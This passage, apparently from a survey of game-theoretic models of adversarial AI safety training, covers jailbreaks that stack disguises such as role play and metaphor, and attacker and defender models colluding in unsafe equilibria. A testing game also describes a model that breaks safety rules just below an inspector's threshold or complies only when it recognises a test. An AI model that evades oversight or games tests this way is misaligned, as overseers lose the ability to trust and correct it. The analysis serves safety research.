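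A defender that refuses in every risky state never fails. Its last answer in any conversation came in a safe state and was followed only by refusals, so by the definition of a safe state the conversation can't be harmful. If the defender never answered, the conversation consists only of refusals, which the theorem assumes to be harmless.

An exact watchman may need many states. Suppose a harmful request has m fragments, which can arrive in any order. The watchman must record which fragments have appeared, and there are 2^m possible sets. It can't merge two of these sets, because sending the fragments missing from one of them would complete the request in that case but not in the other. With 20 fragments, it needs 1,048,576 states, but 20 bits of memory, one for each fragment, can represent them all.

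When a harmful request is split into parts, recognising that the parts complete it can be harder than remembering them. If the defender has stored N items and can only query a black box about whether a given subset is harmful in combination with the new prompt, it may need 2^N queries to check for a harmful combination. If adding items to a harmful set never makes it harmless, one query about the whole set is enough.

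A watchman that makes mistakes gives a weaker guarantee. If it misses any given risky point with probability at most δ, the failure probability over N turns is at most Nδ. For ten turns and δ = 0.001, this bound is 1%. But δ must be the miss rate at the worst point in a conversation, not the average, because an attacker who finds one risky history that the watchman always misses can use it every time.

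The watchman helps only if malicious and benign users have different histories. The theorem assumes that every point where a benign user needs an answer is safe to answer, which is false if a malicious user can reproduce the whole benign conversation. The single-prompt example has no earlier history to record. A malicious user can also spread fragments over several accounts. *Reflections and Fragments* covers coordinated attackers only when the defender sees all their messages as one conversation.

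### Hiding intent behind combinations of skills

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study attackers who hide their intent. ICML 2026 published the paper as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*. A skill here is a way of disguising a request, such as role play, metaphor or a fictional setting, and the attacker may combine several.

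The attacker is given a random intent and chooses k skills to hide it. The defender divides a total effort budget c among all pairs of an intent and a skill combination. In the basic version, effort on one pair doesn't help with any other, and the probability of catching an attack equals the effort on its pair, capped at 1. The attacker's reward is 1 if the attack gets through and 0 otherwise, and the defender tries to minimise that reward, so the game is zero-sum.

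If there are n skill combinations and the most common intent has probability p, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

1 − cp/n.

The defender protects only the most common intent. It divides its whole budget equally among the combinations because the attacker would exploit any with less protection. For a given budget and number of combinations, the attacker does best when all intents are equally likely.

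With ten skills, six equally likely intents and a defender budget of 5, the attacker succeeds 91.7% of the time using one skill. Ten skills make 45 pairs, so the rate rises to 98.1% when the attacker combines two. As the number of combinations grows, the success rate approaches 100%, and the defender would have to increase its budget in proportion to keep the rate from rising.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that defences don't carry over from one disguise to another. If effort against an intent protected equally against all its disguises, one unit would cover the whole intent. A budget of 5 would cover five of the six intents, and the success rate would fall to 16.7%. Real defences carry over partially, so the attacker's advantage depends on how well safety training generalises.

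In an appendix, Wu and colleagues make the game more realistic by assuming that disguising a request also makes the answer less useful, so the attacker's best number of skills is finite. In the example, a second skill isn't worth adding if it makes the answer more than about 7% less useful. They also assume that the defender gets only a noisy signal of the attacker's intent, and that this signal becomes less informative as the attacker adds skills. But the payoffs don't include the defender's errors on benign requests, so the model can't determine when the defender should refuse an ambiguous prompt.

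The appendix also recommends treating the observed rate of harmful intents as a lower bound, because disguised attacks go unnoticed. This can change the defender's policy abruptly. With payoffs of 1 and −9, if a developer observes a rate of 5% but assumes 12% as a precaution, the defender switches from answering every ambiguous request to refusing them all.

Wu and colleagues also propose a defence that misleads the attacker. The defender appears to accept a malicious request but gives a harmless, uninformative answer, so the attacker wrongly concludes it has found a weakness and keeps using the same disguise. The defender can then concentrate on that disguise. In the example, this again reduces the success rate to 16.7%.

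The proof that no allocation of the budget does better assumes the attacker has already fallen for the deception, and an attacker who checks whether the answers work may not. The model also leaves out benign users, who would get the same uninformative answers whenever the defender mistook them for attackers.

In experiments on GPT-3.5, the share of attempts that got past the filters and gave the attacker some help rose from 20% with two available skills to 31% with five and 45% with ten. Combining two skills raised it to 50%. The direction of these results agrees with the theory, though GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models and the experiment used only ten skills.

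### Beliefs about prompts that nobody sends

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium lets the defender believe anything about who sent a prompt that no sender uses in equilibrium, and economists have proposed refinements that limit this freedom. Under the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps introduced in 1987, the defender should rule out any type of sender that couldn't gain from the prompt under any reasonable response. If only a benign user could gain, the defender should conclude that the sender is benign.

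The criterion works well in Wolitzky's example of education because education costs more for less productive workers. Suppose workers have productivity 1 or 2, employers pay what they believe a worker is worth, and s units of education cost a worker s divided by their productivity. A worker with productivity 1 would never get more than 1 unit of education to raise their wage from 1 to 2. Employers who see slightly more than 1 unit should therefore conclude that the worker has productivity 2.

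Harmful and benign users can usually change their wording without lowering their payoff, and both want an answer. Suppose 20% of requests are harmful and the defender refuses everything. A user then tries a new wording, perhaps one that mentions a professional reason. Either type would gain 1 from an answer, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither as the source of the new wording. The defender can still believe that it comes from harmful users and refuse it, so the equilibrium satisfies the criterion.

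*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) introduces a stricter test, D1. Under D1, the defender rules out a type if another type would strictly gain from the prompt whenever the first would at least break even. D1 doesn't help either, because both types gain from any positive chance of an answer and break even on a refusal.

Refinements also fail to rule out the equilibrium at 5%, where every harmful request succeeds. Everyone sends the prompt, so Bayes' rule determines the defender's belief and leaves nothing to refine. If wording does not itself affect payoffs, we can rewrite any equilibrium so that both types use every possible wording in the same proportions. This keeps the outcome the same and leaves no unsent prompts for a refinement to apply to.

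Equilibrium refinements start to matter when a signal lowers harmful users' payoffs more than benign users'. Suppose users can verify their profession, which lowers a benign user's payoff by 0.2 and a harmful user's by 1.5, because the harmful user has to forge the evidence. A harmful user would then lose at least 0.5 by verifying, whatever the defender does. The intuitive criterion therefore requires the defender to treat verified users as benign and answer them, so refusing everything is no longer an acceptable equilibrium. Benign users verify and harmful users don't, so the defender can answer only the benign users.

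The result is less safe if forging verification lowers a harmful user's payoff by only 0.6. The intuitive criterion no longer rules out that a verified user is harmful, because harmful users could gain 0.4 by verifying. D1 still rules this out, because benign users gain from verifying whenever the chance of an answer is above 20%, while harmful users gain only when it is above 60%. The equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything therefore fails D1. But if the defender always answered verified users, harmful users would verify too.

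In the only equilibrium that survives the refinement, all benign users verify, harmful users verify 44% of the time, and the defender answers 60% of verified requests. Exactly 10% of verified requests are harmful, so the defender is indifferent between answering and refusing. The defender is more useful than when it refused everything, but less safe, because about 27% of harmful requests succeed instead of none.

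## Several equilibria and how one is selected

A general-sum game can have several equilibria that differ in the players' rewards and in how safe the defender is. Refinements don't always reduce them to one. In the two-prompt game with the penalty, the unsafe equilibria disappear once the attacker sometimes sends B by mistake. But other games have unsafe equilibria that remain despite such mistakes, because each player would lose reward by changing policy alone.

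### The mild-severe game

Suppose the attacker can send mild prompts, which cause minor slips at worst, or severe prompts, which may cause dangerous answers. The defender can be fragile or robust. A fragile defender is more helpful with mild prompts but gives dangerous answers to severe ones, while a robust defender is cautious with both. In each cell, the first number is the attacker's payoff and the second is the defender's.

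| | Fragile defender | Robust defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild prompts** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Severe prompts** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

The attacker earns 2 for getting a fragile defender to make minor slips. It earns a novelty bonus of 1 for severe prompts, whether or not the attack succeeds. It earns nothing extra for a dangerous answer, which could happen if its grader detected only common kinds of failure.

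Two of the equilibria are pure, meaning that neither player randomises. In one, the attacker sends mild prompts and the defender is fragile. Switching alone would reduce the attacker's reward from 2 to 1, or the defender's from 3 to 2. In the other, the attacker sends severe prompts and the defender is robust. Switching alone would reduce the attacker's reward from 1 to 0, or the defender's from 1 to −2.

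There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let m be the probability that the attacker sends mild prompts and f the probability that the defender is fragile. The attacker earns 2f from mild prompts and 1 from severe ones, so it is indifferent when f = 1/2. The defender earns 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2 if fragile and 2m + (1 − m) = m + 1 if robust, so it is indifferent when m = 3/4.

| Equilibrium | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Defender's average payoff on severe prompts |
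|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, fragile | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| Severe, robust | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the safety payoff is the defender's payoff, all three equilibria are safe on path, but only the robust one is safe at every prompt. The mixed equilibrium counts as safe on path even though a quarter of its prompts are severe, because good results on mild prompts outweigh the dangerous answers.

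The rare severe prompts that trembles introduce don't remove the fragile equilibrium, because the defender does better by staying fragile as long as fewer than a quarter of prompts are severe. Both pure equilibria are therefore perfect and proper.

The game assumes that the defender can't be both robust on severe prompts and fully helpful on mild ones. If it could, it would earn 3 on mild prompts and 1 on severe ones, and requiring a best response to every prompt would make it safe. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so caution can spread to harmless ones, as it did in the WildTeaming experiments when the safety examples were all harmful requests.

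### Why policies from different equilibria don't combine

In a zero-sum game, a defender from one equilibrium does equally well against the attacker from any other. This does not hold in the mild-severe game, where the fragile defender earns 3 against the attacker from its own equilibrium but −2 against the attacker from the robust equilibrium.

The zero-sum proof began with the inequality U(A₁, D₁) ≤ U(A₂, D₁), where U is the defender's payoff. This inequality is false if A₁ sends mild prompts, A₂ sends severe prompts and D₁ is fragile, because the defender's payoff is 3 against A₁ and −2 against A₂. The attacker prefers mild prompts because they earn it 2 rather than 1, but when the two rewards are not exact opposites, that preference implies nothing about the defender's payoff.

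Mixing the two pure equilibria doesn't produce an equilibrium either. If each player chose between its two policies with equal probability, a fragile defender would earn 0.5 on average and a robust one 1.5, so the defender would switch to always being robust.

A developer who ran training several times and kept the defender with the highest reward would therefore choose the fragile one. Testing each defender against the attackers from the other runs would reveal the mistake, because the robust defender never earns less than 1.

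Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red against a varied population of defenders so that it doesn't overfit to one defender's quirks. In the mild-severe game, a population could remove the fragile equilibrium. An attacker that couldn't tell the defenders apart would send severe prompts once more than half of them were robust, and the fragile ones would then have to change. But GPT-Red can query its current defender before submitting an attack. An attacker with that ability could send mild prompts to fragile defenders and severe prompts to robust ones, which would leave both equilibria in place.

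### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. One is payoff dominance, which selects an equilibrium if every player does better in it than in any other. The fragile equilibrium gives the attacker 2 and the defender 3, more than either gets in any other, so payoff dominance selects the fragile defender.

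Risk dominance takes into account what players stand to lose if they misjudge each other. For a game with two players and two policies each, it compares the products of the players' deviation losses, the amounts they would lose by leaving each equilibrium alone:

- **Mild, fragile:** (2 − 1) × (3 − 2) = 1
- **Severe, robust:** (1 − 0) × (1 − (−2)) = 3

The robust equilibrium has the larger product, so risk dominance selects the robust defender. To see why, suppose each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either policy. The attacker expects a reward of 1 from either kind of prompt, while the defender expects 0.5 from being fragile and 1.5 from being robust. The defender should be fragile only if it is more than 75% sure that the attacker will send mild prompts.

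Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Neither criterion measures safety. Risk dominance selects the robust defender here only because the defender's reward function penalises dangerous answers heavily enough. If a lenient grader gave the fragile defender 0.5 instead of −2 on severe prompts, the robust equilibrium's product of deviation losses would fall from 3 to 0.5, and both criteria would select the fragile defender.

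The attacker's rewards also affect which equilibrium is selected. With a novelty bonus of n instead of 1, the products are 2 − n for the fragile equilibrium and 3n for the robust one. The robust equilibrium is risk-dominant if n is above 0.5, and the fragile one does not exist if n is above 2. Raising the attacker's reward for a dangerous answer by more than 1 would also eliminate the fragile equilibrium, because the attacker would then get more than 2 from severe prompts against a fragile defender.

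Both criteria describe players who compare equilibria before choosing one. Training involves no such comparison, so the criteria alone don't predict which equilibrium it will reach.

### Tacit collusion

The fragile equilibrium resembles tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. The attacker does not exploit the severe weakness, the defender keeps making the minor slips that the attacker is rewarded for finding, and both receive higher rewards than in the robust equilibrium. This harms the people who later receive dangerous answers.

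This kind of collusion doesn't require the models to communicate or intend anything, since each follows its own reward. It is also more stable than much collusion between firms. A firm can often gain for a while by undercutting its rivals, and holds back only because a price war might follow. In the fragile equilibrium, neither player could gain even briefly by changing policy alone. This kind of collusion is impossible in a zero-sum game, because no outcome is better for both players than another.

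### One model in both roles

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a single model playing both attacker and defender can also end up colluding with itself. They criticise the system of Liu and colleagues, in which both roles share one set of weights, θ, so training has to improve attack and defence at once. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these two aims conflict and that the model settles into "self-consistency", a compromise in which its attacks no longer seriously test its defence.

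They define the two objectives as

J_D(θ) = E[r(x, y)] and J_A(θ) = E[−r(x, y)],

where r is the defender's reward and the same model writes both the prompt x and the response y. Their second equation estimates what happens to the attacker's objective after a small step of size η that improves the defender:

J_A(θ + η∇J_D) ≈ J_A(θ) + η⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩.

The term in angle brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. La Malfa and colleagues say that when the gradients are aligned, improving the defender also improves the attacker.

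With these definitions, J_A is the exact negative of J_D for every θ, so ∇J_A = −∇J_D and the inner product of the two gradients is −‖∇J_D‖², which is never positive. The gradients also add up to zero, so a program that gave them equal weight wouldn't change the model.

Their first equation, for the combined update, gives a nonzero result because it includes only part of each gradient. The weights affect the reward through both the prompts and the responses, but the equation includes only the effect through responses for the defender and only the effect through prompts for the attacker. The training program of Liu and colleagues also applies each role's reward only to the text written in that role.

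Part of the argument survives under this rule. Let g_D and g_A be the partial gradients for the defender's responses and the attacker's prompts. A small step along g_D + g_A has two effects, each in proportion to η:

- The defender's payoff on the attacker's current prompts changes by ‖g_D‖² + ⟨g_A, g_D⟩.
- The attacker's payoff against the current defender changes by ‖g_A‖² + ⟨g_A, g_D⟩.

The inner product of the attacker's and defender's gradients affects each role's rate of improvement only when the two roles share weights, and it can be positive or negative. If both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is −0.6, each role improves at 40% of the speed it would have with separate weights. If the inner product is 0.6, each improves at 160% of that speed, which might happen if learning how jailbreaks work also helps the model recognise them.

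One role can even get worse. If the attacker's gradient doubles in length but keeps its direction, the inner product is −1.2 and the defender's change is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise rewards separately for each role, which keeps the rewards on a similar scale.

A developer couldn't detect this interference from the defender's average reward in training. That reward changes by ‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖² whether or not the roles share weights, because the inner products cancel. The developer would have to measure the inner product directly or test each role against a fixed opponent.

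La Malfa and colleagues also point out that when the defender resists an attack, the update makes that attack less likely, so the model avoids prompts it can already handle. But a separate attacker would abandon failed attacks too, so this doesn't show that sharing weights causes the problem.

Collusion is a greater worry in a general-sum game than in a zero-sum one. Applying the full gradients of both rewards to one model would train it to maximise their sum. In the mild-severe game, that sum is 5 with mild prompts and a fragile defender and at most 2 otherwise, so training would favour the fragile outcome. Limiting each role's update to its own text removes this bias, but the fragile equilibrium still exists.

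Paulus and colleagues raise two further objections to shared weights. First, the attacker may refuse to write attacks, which is plausible if learning to refuse harmful requests carries over to the attacker's task. In their experiments, the standard Llama model did refuse, so they used a version with its safety training removed as the attacker. Second, they argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong to me, because the risk depends on whether outsiders can get the finished model to act as the attacker.

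The available evidence doesn't suggest a complete collapse. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. When one model learned both roles, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But the two set-ups differ both in whether the defender learns and in whether the roles share weights. La Malfa and colleagues test the effect of sharing more directly by giving each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights.

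### Cooperation by design

A training game can also be designed for cooperation. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, in which a conversation agent answers users and a feedback agent helps it improve. The feedback agent labels each answer as unsafe, a needless refusal or satisfactory. If the answer is unsafe or a needless refusal, the feedback agent also writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer.

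The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is both safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the change in the conversation agent's reward after the revision, so its advice earns 1 if it turns a bad answer into a good one and −1 if it spoils a good answer. The feedback agent gets this reward only if it labelled the original answer correctly. Because it gains by helping rather than by causing failures, it has no reason to leave a weakness alone, unlike the attacker in the mild-severe game.

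Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and allowed one round of feedback. The table gives averages over three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of benign ones.

| System | Successful attacks | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Conversation agent trained alone, plus a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
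| Both agents, without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL, training only the feedback agent | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, training both agents | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter reduced successful attacks but increased refusals, because it could block answers but not repair them. WaltzRL did better on both measures. Rewarding the feedback agent for the quality of the revised answer, instead of how much the revision improved the answer, raised successful attacks to 8.4% but lowered refusals slightly to 6.7%.

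Cooperation doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium either. In one possible equilibrium, the feedback agent gives useless advice and the conversation agent ignores all advice, because neither gains by changing its behavior alone. WaltzRL may help avoid this outcome by first training the feedback agent with a frozen conversation agent that already follows instructions, then training the two together. Zhang and colleagues chose this order because a well-trained conversation agent makes too few mistakes for the feedback agent to learn from, not to avoid this equilibrium.

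Neither agent in WaltzRL searches for new failures, so WaltzRL doesn't replace an attacker. The harmful prompts come from existing datasets, and the tests use fixed prompts rather than an attacker trained against the pair. Zhang and colleagues argue that deploying both agents makes attacks harder because an attacker has to get past both. Liu and colleagues deploy only the defender.

### Checking that every equilibrium is safe

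If a game may have several equilibria, a developer might want to check that the defender is safe in all of them. This is easy for small games like the mild-severe game, but no known method is fast for all larger general-sum games.

According to *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017), Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that several problems about equilibria are NP-complete. These include deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium and whether it has an equilibrium that uses only actions from a given set. If the only defender policies in that set are safe ones, the second problem is to decide whether a safe equilibrium exists. No known algorithm quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe there is none.

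*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves many of these results with a single construction, which converts any logical formula into a two-player game with a default action. Both players choosing the default action is always an equilibrium, and each earns 0. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, there is another equilibrium in which both players randomise over actions representing those values, and each earns 1. Otherwise, the default equilibrium is the only one.

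Suppose f is the defender's only safe policy. Every equilibrium is then safe exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula, so checking that every equilibrium is safe is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Knowing that one safe equilibrium exists doesn't help, because the default equilibrium is safe and exists whether or not the formula has a solution. Any unsafe equilibrium of this game gives both players more reward than the safe one, as the fragile equilibrium does in the mild-severe game.

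Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that deciding whether some equilibrium uses a particular action is NP-hard, so a developer has no known fast method that works in general for ruling out even one known unsafe policy. Counting the equilibria is also hard. Zero-sum games are much easier, because linear programming solves them in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

The difficulty remains even when approximate equilibria are acceptable. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) gives hardness results for finding two approximate equilibria that differ by a given amount. A developer who has found one approximately stable pair of models may therefore have no efficient way to tell whether a very different pair is also approximately stable.

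These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular training game may be easier. But they measure difficulty relative to the size of the payoff table, which for a real language model is too large to write out, let alone search. Even with ten prompts and three possible responses to each, the defender has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies that don't randomise.

A developer can avoid the search by proving that all equilibria of a certain kind are safe. Wen and colleagues do this for subgame-perfect equilibria by considering each prompt separately, which works because their defender can choose its response to one prompt without affecting the others. The defender in the mild-severe game cannot choose its responses independently, and neither can a language model whose weights affect every response.

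## Who commits first

The definition of a Nash equilibrium is the same for attacker and defender, but in practice they are rarely in the same position. A developer who releases a model usually fixes its weights, and outsiders can then study it for as long as they like before they attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, observes it and best-responds. Commitment can determine which of several outcomes the players reach, but the leader picks the one that earns it the most reward, which may not be safe.

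### Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's policy earns it as much as possible, given that the follower will best-respond to whatever the leader chooses. The follower may have several best responses that are equally good for itself but not for the leader, so the definition needs a rule for ties. Let π_L be the leader's policy, BR(π_L) the set of the follower's best responses to it, and U_L the leader's expected payoff. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader solves

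max over π_L of [ max over π_F in BR(π_L) of U_L(π_L, π_F) ].

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so the inner maximum becomes a minimum.

Most applied work uses the strong version, which assumes that the follower, here the attacker, breaks ties in the leader's favour. The usual justification is that the leader can change its policy very slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants. Another reason for using the strong version is that a weak equilibrium may not exist.

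### Speaking first and committing first

The attacker moves first in any single exchange, but sending a prompt commits it only to that prompt. A player commits first in the Stackelberg sense when it fixes its whole policy and the other player adapts to it. A released model therefore commits first, because its policy is fixed while attackers adapt their prompts to it.

The two-prompt game with the penalty on B shows how much depends on the order.

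| Order of play | How often the defender may answer B unsafely in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends a prompt, and the defender best-responds to that prompt | Never |
| The attacker commits to a policy, and the defender best-responds to the policy | Any rate |
| The defender commits to a policy, and the penalised attacker best-responds | Any rate |
| The defender commits to a policy, and an attacker without the penalty best-responds | Never |

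The first row is the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the second, the attacker commits to sending only A, so the defender's payoff doesn't depend on how it would answer B. In the third, the attacker sends A regardless of how the defender would answer B, so the defender gains nothing by committing to refuse B. Only the last row describes a released model facing outsiders. A developer who wants the safety benefit of committing first has to plan for the rewards of real attackers, which may differ from the training attacker's.

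When training alternates between the attacker and the defender, as in MAGIC, each is held fixed while the other trains. Neither is a Stackelberg leader, though, because neither is trained to account for how the other will react.

### What commitment is worth to the leader

A leader can always commit to its policy from the Nash equilibrium that gives it the highest reward. The follower's policy from that equilibrium is a best response to it. If it is the only best response, the follower will play it and the leader will earn its Nash payoff. The leader may earn more by committing to a different policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) states that in smooth games with continuous policies, the leader earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium if the follower has exactly one best response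 to every policy of the leader.

With strong tie-breaking, the same argument works without unique best responses. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives a more general result for finite two-player games in which the leader may commit to a random mixture of actions, including exceptional games with unavoidable ties. The leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in Nash equilibria and in correlated equilibria, where a shared random signal coordinates the players. Their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), reports that the leader's payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in generic games.

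Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players, so they give no general assurance to a defender that faces several attackers with separate aims. The leader must also be able to randomise. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two weaknesses, and it loses 1 if the attacker hits the other. It always loses 1 if it commits to guarding a particular one, but only 1/2 on average if it commits to choosing between them at random.

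Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, study a leader that can't randomise. Their defender is a classifier, a single neural network of fixed size, and the attacker makes small changes to its inputs so that it mislabels them. The game is zero-sum. With a finite set of examples, committing first never gives the classifier a lower equilibrium loss than committing second or choosing at the same time as the attacker. But committing first matches how people use classifiers, and with a suitable loss function, the resulting equilibrium network is the most accurate under attack of all networks with the same structure.

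A language model that samples its responses commits to a random mixture of them. In a finite zero-sum game where players can randomise, Nash and Stackelberg equilibria give each player the same payoff, so the order of commitment affects payoffs only when the rewards are not exact opposites.

### A testing game

Suppose a tester decides whether to check each of a model's responses, and the model decides whether to comply with its safety rules or violate them. The model can't tell which responses the tester will check. In each cell, the first number is the tester's payoff and the second is the model's.

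| | Model complies | Model violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| **No test** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If the model always complied, the tester would stop testing, and the model would then always violate. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mixed. Let t be the probability of a test and v the probability of a violation. The tester earns −(1 − v) − 3v = −1 − 2v if it tests and −10v if it doesn't, so it is indifferent when v = 1/8. The model earns 0 if it complies and (1 − t) − 4t = 1 − 5t if it violates, so it is indifferent when t = 1/5.

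Suppose the tester commits to checking 21% of responses, and the model learns this. A violation earns the model 1 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.05 on average, so it always complies. The tester earns −0.21, compared with −1.25 in the Nash equilibrium.

If the model commits first, a tester that observes its violation rate v gains by testing only if v is above 1/8. The model can therefore commit to violating one time in eight, or very slightly less, and the tester never checks it.

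| Who commits first | Responses tested | Violations | Tester's payoff | Model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Nash) | 20% | 12.5% | −1.25 | 0 |
| Tester | Just over 20% | None | About −0.2 | 0 |
| Model | None | 12.5% | −1.25 | 0.125 |

The tester checks almost the same share of responses in the first two rows. Its commitment works by changing what the model does.

At a test rate of exactly 1/5, the model is indifferent between complying and violating, so the tester's payoff depends on how the tie is broken. If the model complies, the tester earns −0.2. If the model violates, the tester earns −3 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = −8.6. A tester that wrongly expects compliance therefore loses 8.4, although testing one more response in a hundred would have made the model comply and lowered the tester's payoff by only 0.01. This game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium because, when ties are broken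 against the tester, it wants the lowest rate above 1/5, and no such rate exists.

A margin of 0.01 is enough only if the model responds perfectly to small differences in reward. If it instead follows the logit formula with precision κ = 10, it still violates about 38% of the time at a test rate of 21%, and the tester earns −3.35. The tester's best rate is about 32%, where the model violates 0.25% of the time and the tester earns −0.34. A trained model is at best an approximate follower, so a tester should commit to a rate well above the point of indifference.

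The tester also has to keep testing after the model has stopped violating, when each test lowers the tester's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. A developer can ensure this by fixing the test rate in the training program. If the tester were itself a model trained on the payoffs in the table, it would learn to stop testing a compliant model, and the violations would return. The commitment also depends on the model being unable to recognise tests, since otherwise it would comply only when tested.

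Games like this have a long history in arms control and auditing. In 1966, Michael Maschler analysed an inspector who commits first, and Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir extended the idea to incomplete information in 1991. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) concludes that leadership applies naturally to inspection, because an inspector can announce its strategy and commit to it. Researchers have paid less attention to offenders who lead, on the grounds that nobody can credibly commit to breaking the rules. But a model with frozen weights can't change its violation rate in response to testing, so it can be in the leader's position without any intent. A developer who bases the amount of testing only on the model's past violation rate then becomes the follower.

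### Leaders whose rewards ignore safety

In the testing game, the model is safe if the tester commits first, because violations lower the tester's payoff. In the mild-severe game, neither player's commitment makes the model safe, because both players earn the most when the attacker sends mild prompts and the defender is fragile. Whichever player commits first chooses its part of this unsafe equilibrium, and the other responds by playing its own part.

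A developer can instead fix the attacker's policy at 70% mild and 30% severe prompts. A robust defender then earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and a fragile one earns 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, so the defender becomes robust. Against this defender, the attacker's average reward is only 0.3, so an attacker that maximised its own reward would never commit to this mix.

Changing the follower's reward can also work. Suppose the defender commits first, and the follower is an outsider who gains 5 from a dangerous answer, 2 from a minor slip and nothing from a failed attack. This outsider sends severe prompts to any defender that is sometimes fragile, so the defender does best by committing to be robust.

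Huang and colleagues redesign the follower's reward in robust reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Their agent leads, and an adversary that controls the environment follows. A zero-sum adversary tends to create environments in which no policy can succeed, so the agent learns little or becomes too cautious. They instead give the adversary

α × (−R) + (1 − α) × V*,

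where R is the agent's expected return, V* is the highest return that any agent could get in the same environment, and α is between 0 and 1. In training, they estimate V* with a second agent.

Suppose one environment is impossible, so R and V* are both 0, while in another the agent gets R = 4 but could get V* = 10. With α = 1, the adversary earns 0 from the impossible environment and −4 from the other, so it chooses the impossible one. With α = 1/2, it earns 0 from the impossible environment and 3 from the other, so it chooses the one the agent can learn to solve. At this setting the adversary maximises the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible return and the actual one. With α = 0, it ignores the agent's current performance and chooses the environment with the highest possible return.

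Huang and colleagues adjust α automatically during training and report more stable training and more robust agents on robot-control and highway-merging tasks. In safety training, a similar reward would draw the attacker toward prompts that the defender could handle but doesn't, and away from prompts that have no good response. As with the penalty on B, the leader's equilibrium payoff gives no guarantee about environments that the adversary now has a reason to avoid.

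### Which order makes a verifier reliable

The order of commitment also determines whether a model can learn to check claims from another model it can't trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between a verifier and a more powerful prover. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to make it answer yes regardless of the correct answer. In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends the coordinates of a patch, and the verifier checks that patch.

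The game is general-sum. When the correct answer is yes, both players want the verifier to accept, and when it is no, their interests are opposed. A good verifier has two properties:

- **Completeness:** Some prover can convince it in every case where the correct answer is yes.
- **Soundness:** No prover can convince it in any case where the correct answer is no.

Soundness resembles the requirement that a model be safe on every prompt, because it covers every message a prover could send, including those the current prover never sends.

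Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the players learn which case they face. The results fall into four groups.

| Order | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover, and before seeing the case | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the case | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
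| Prover commits first, then the verifier, before either sees the case | No | No | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Verifier sees the case before choosing its policy | No | No | The verifier's policy is just the answer to that case |

To prove the first row, suppose the verifier commits to a policy that sometimes answers wrongly. It could instead commit to a complete and sound policy. The prover is rewarded for a yes, so it would respond with a valid proof wherever one exists, and the verifier would make no errors. The flawed policy was therefore not the verifier's best commitment.

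When both players commit at the same time, this argument fails because the prover doesn't adjust to the verifier's change. If the prover sends meaningless messages, the verifier may as well ignore them. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send better ones, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

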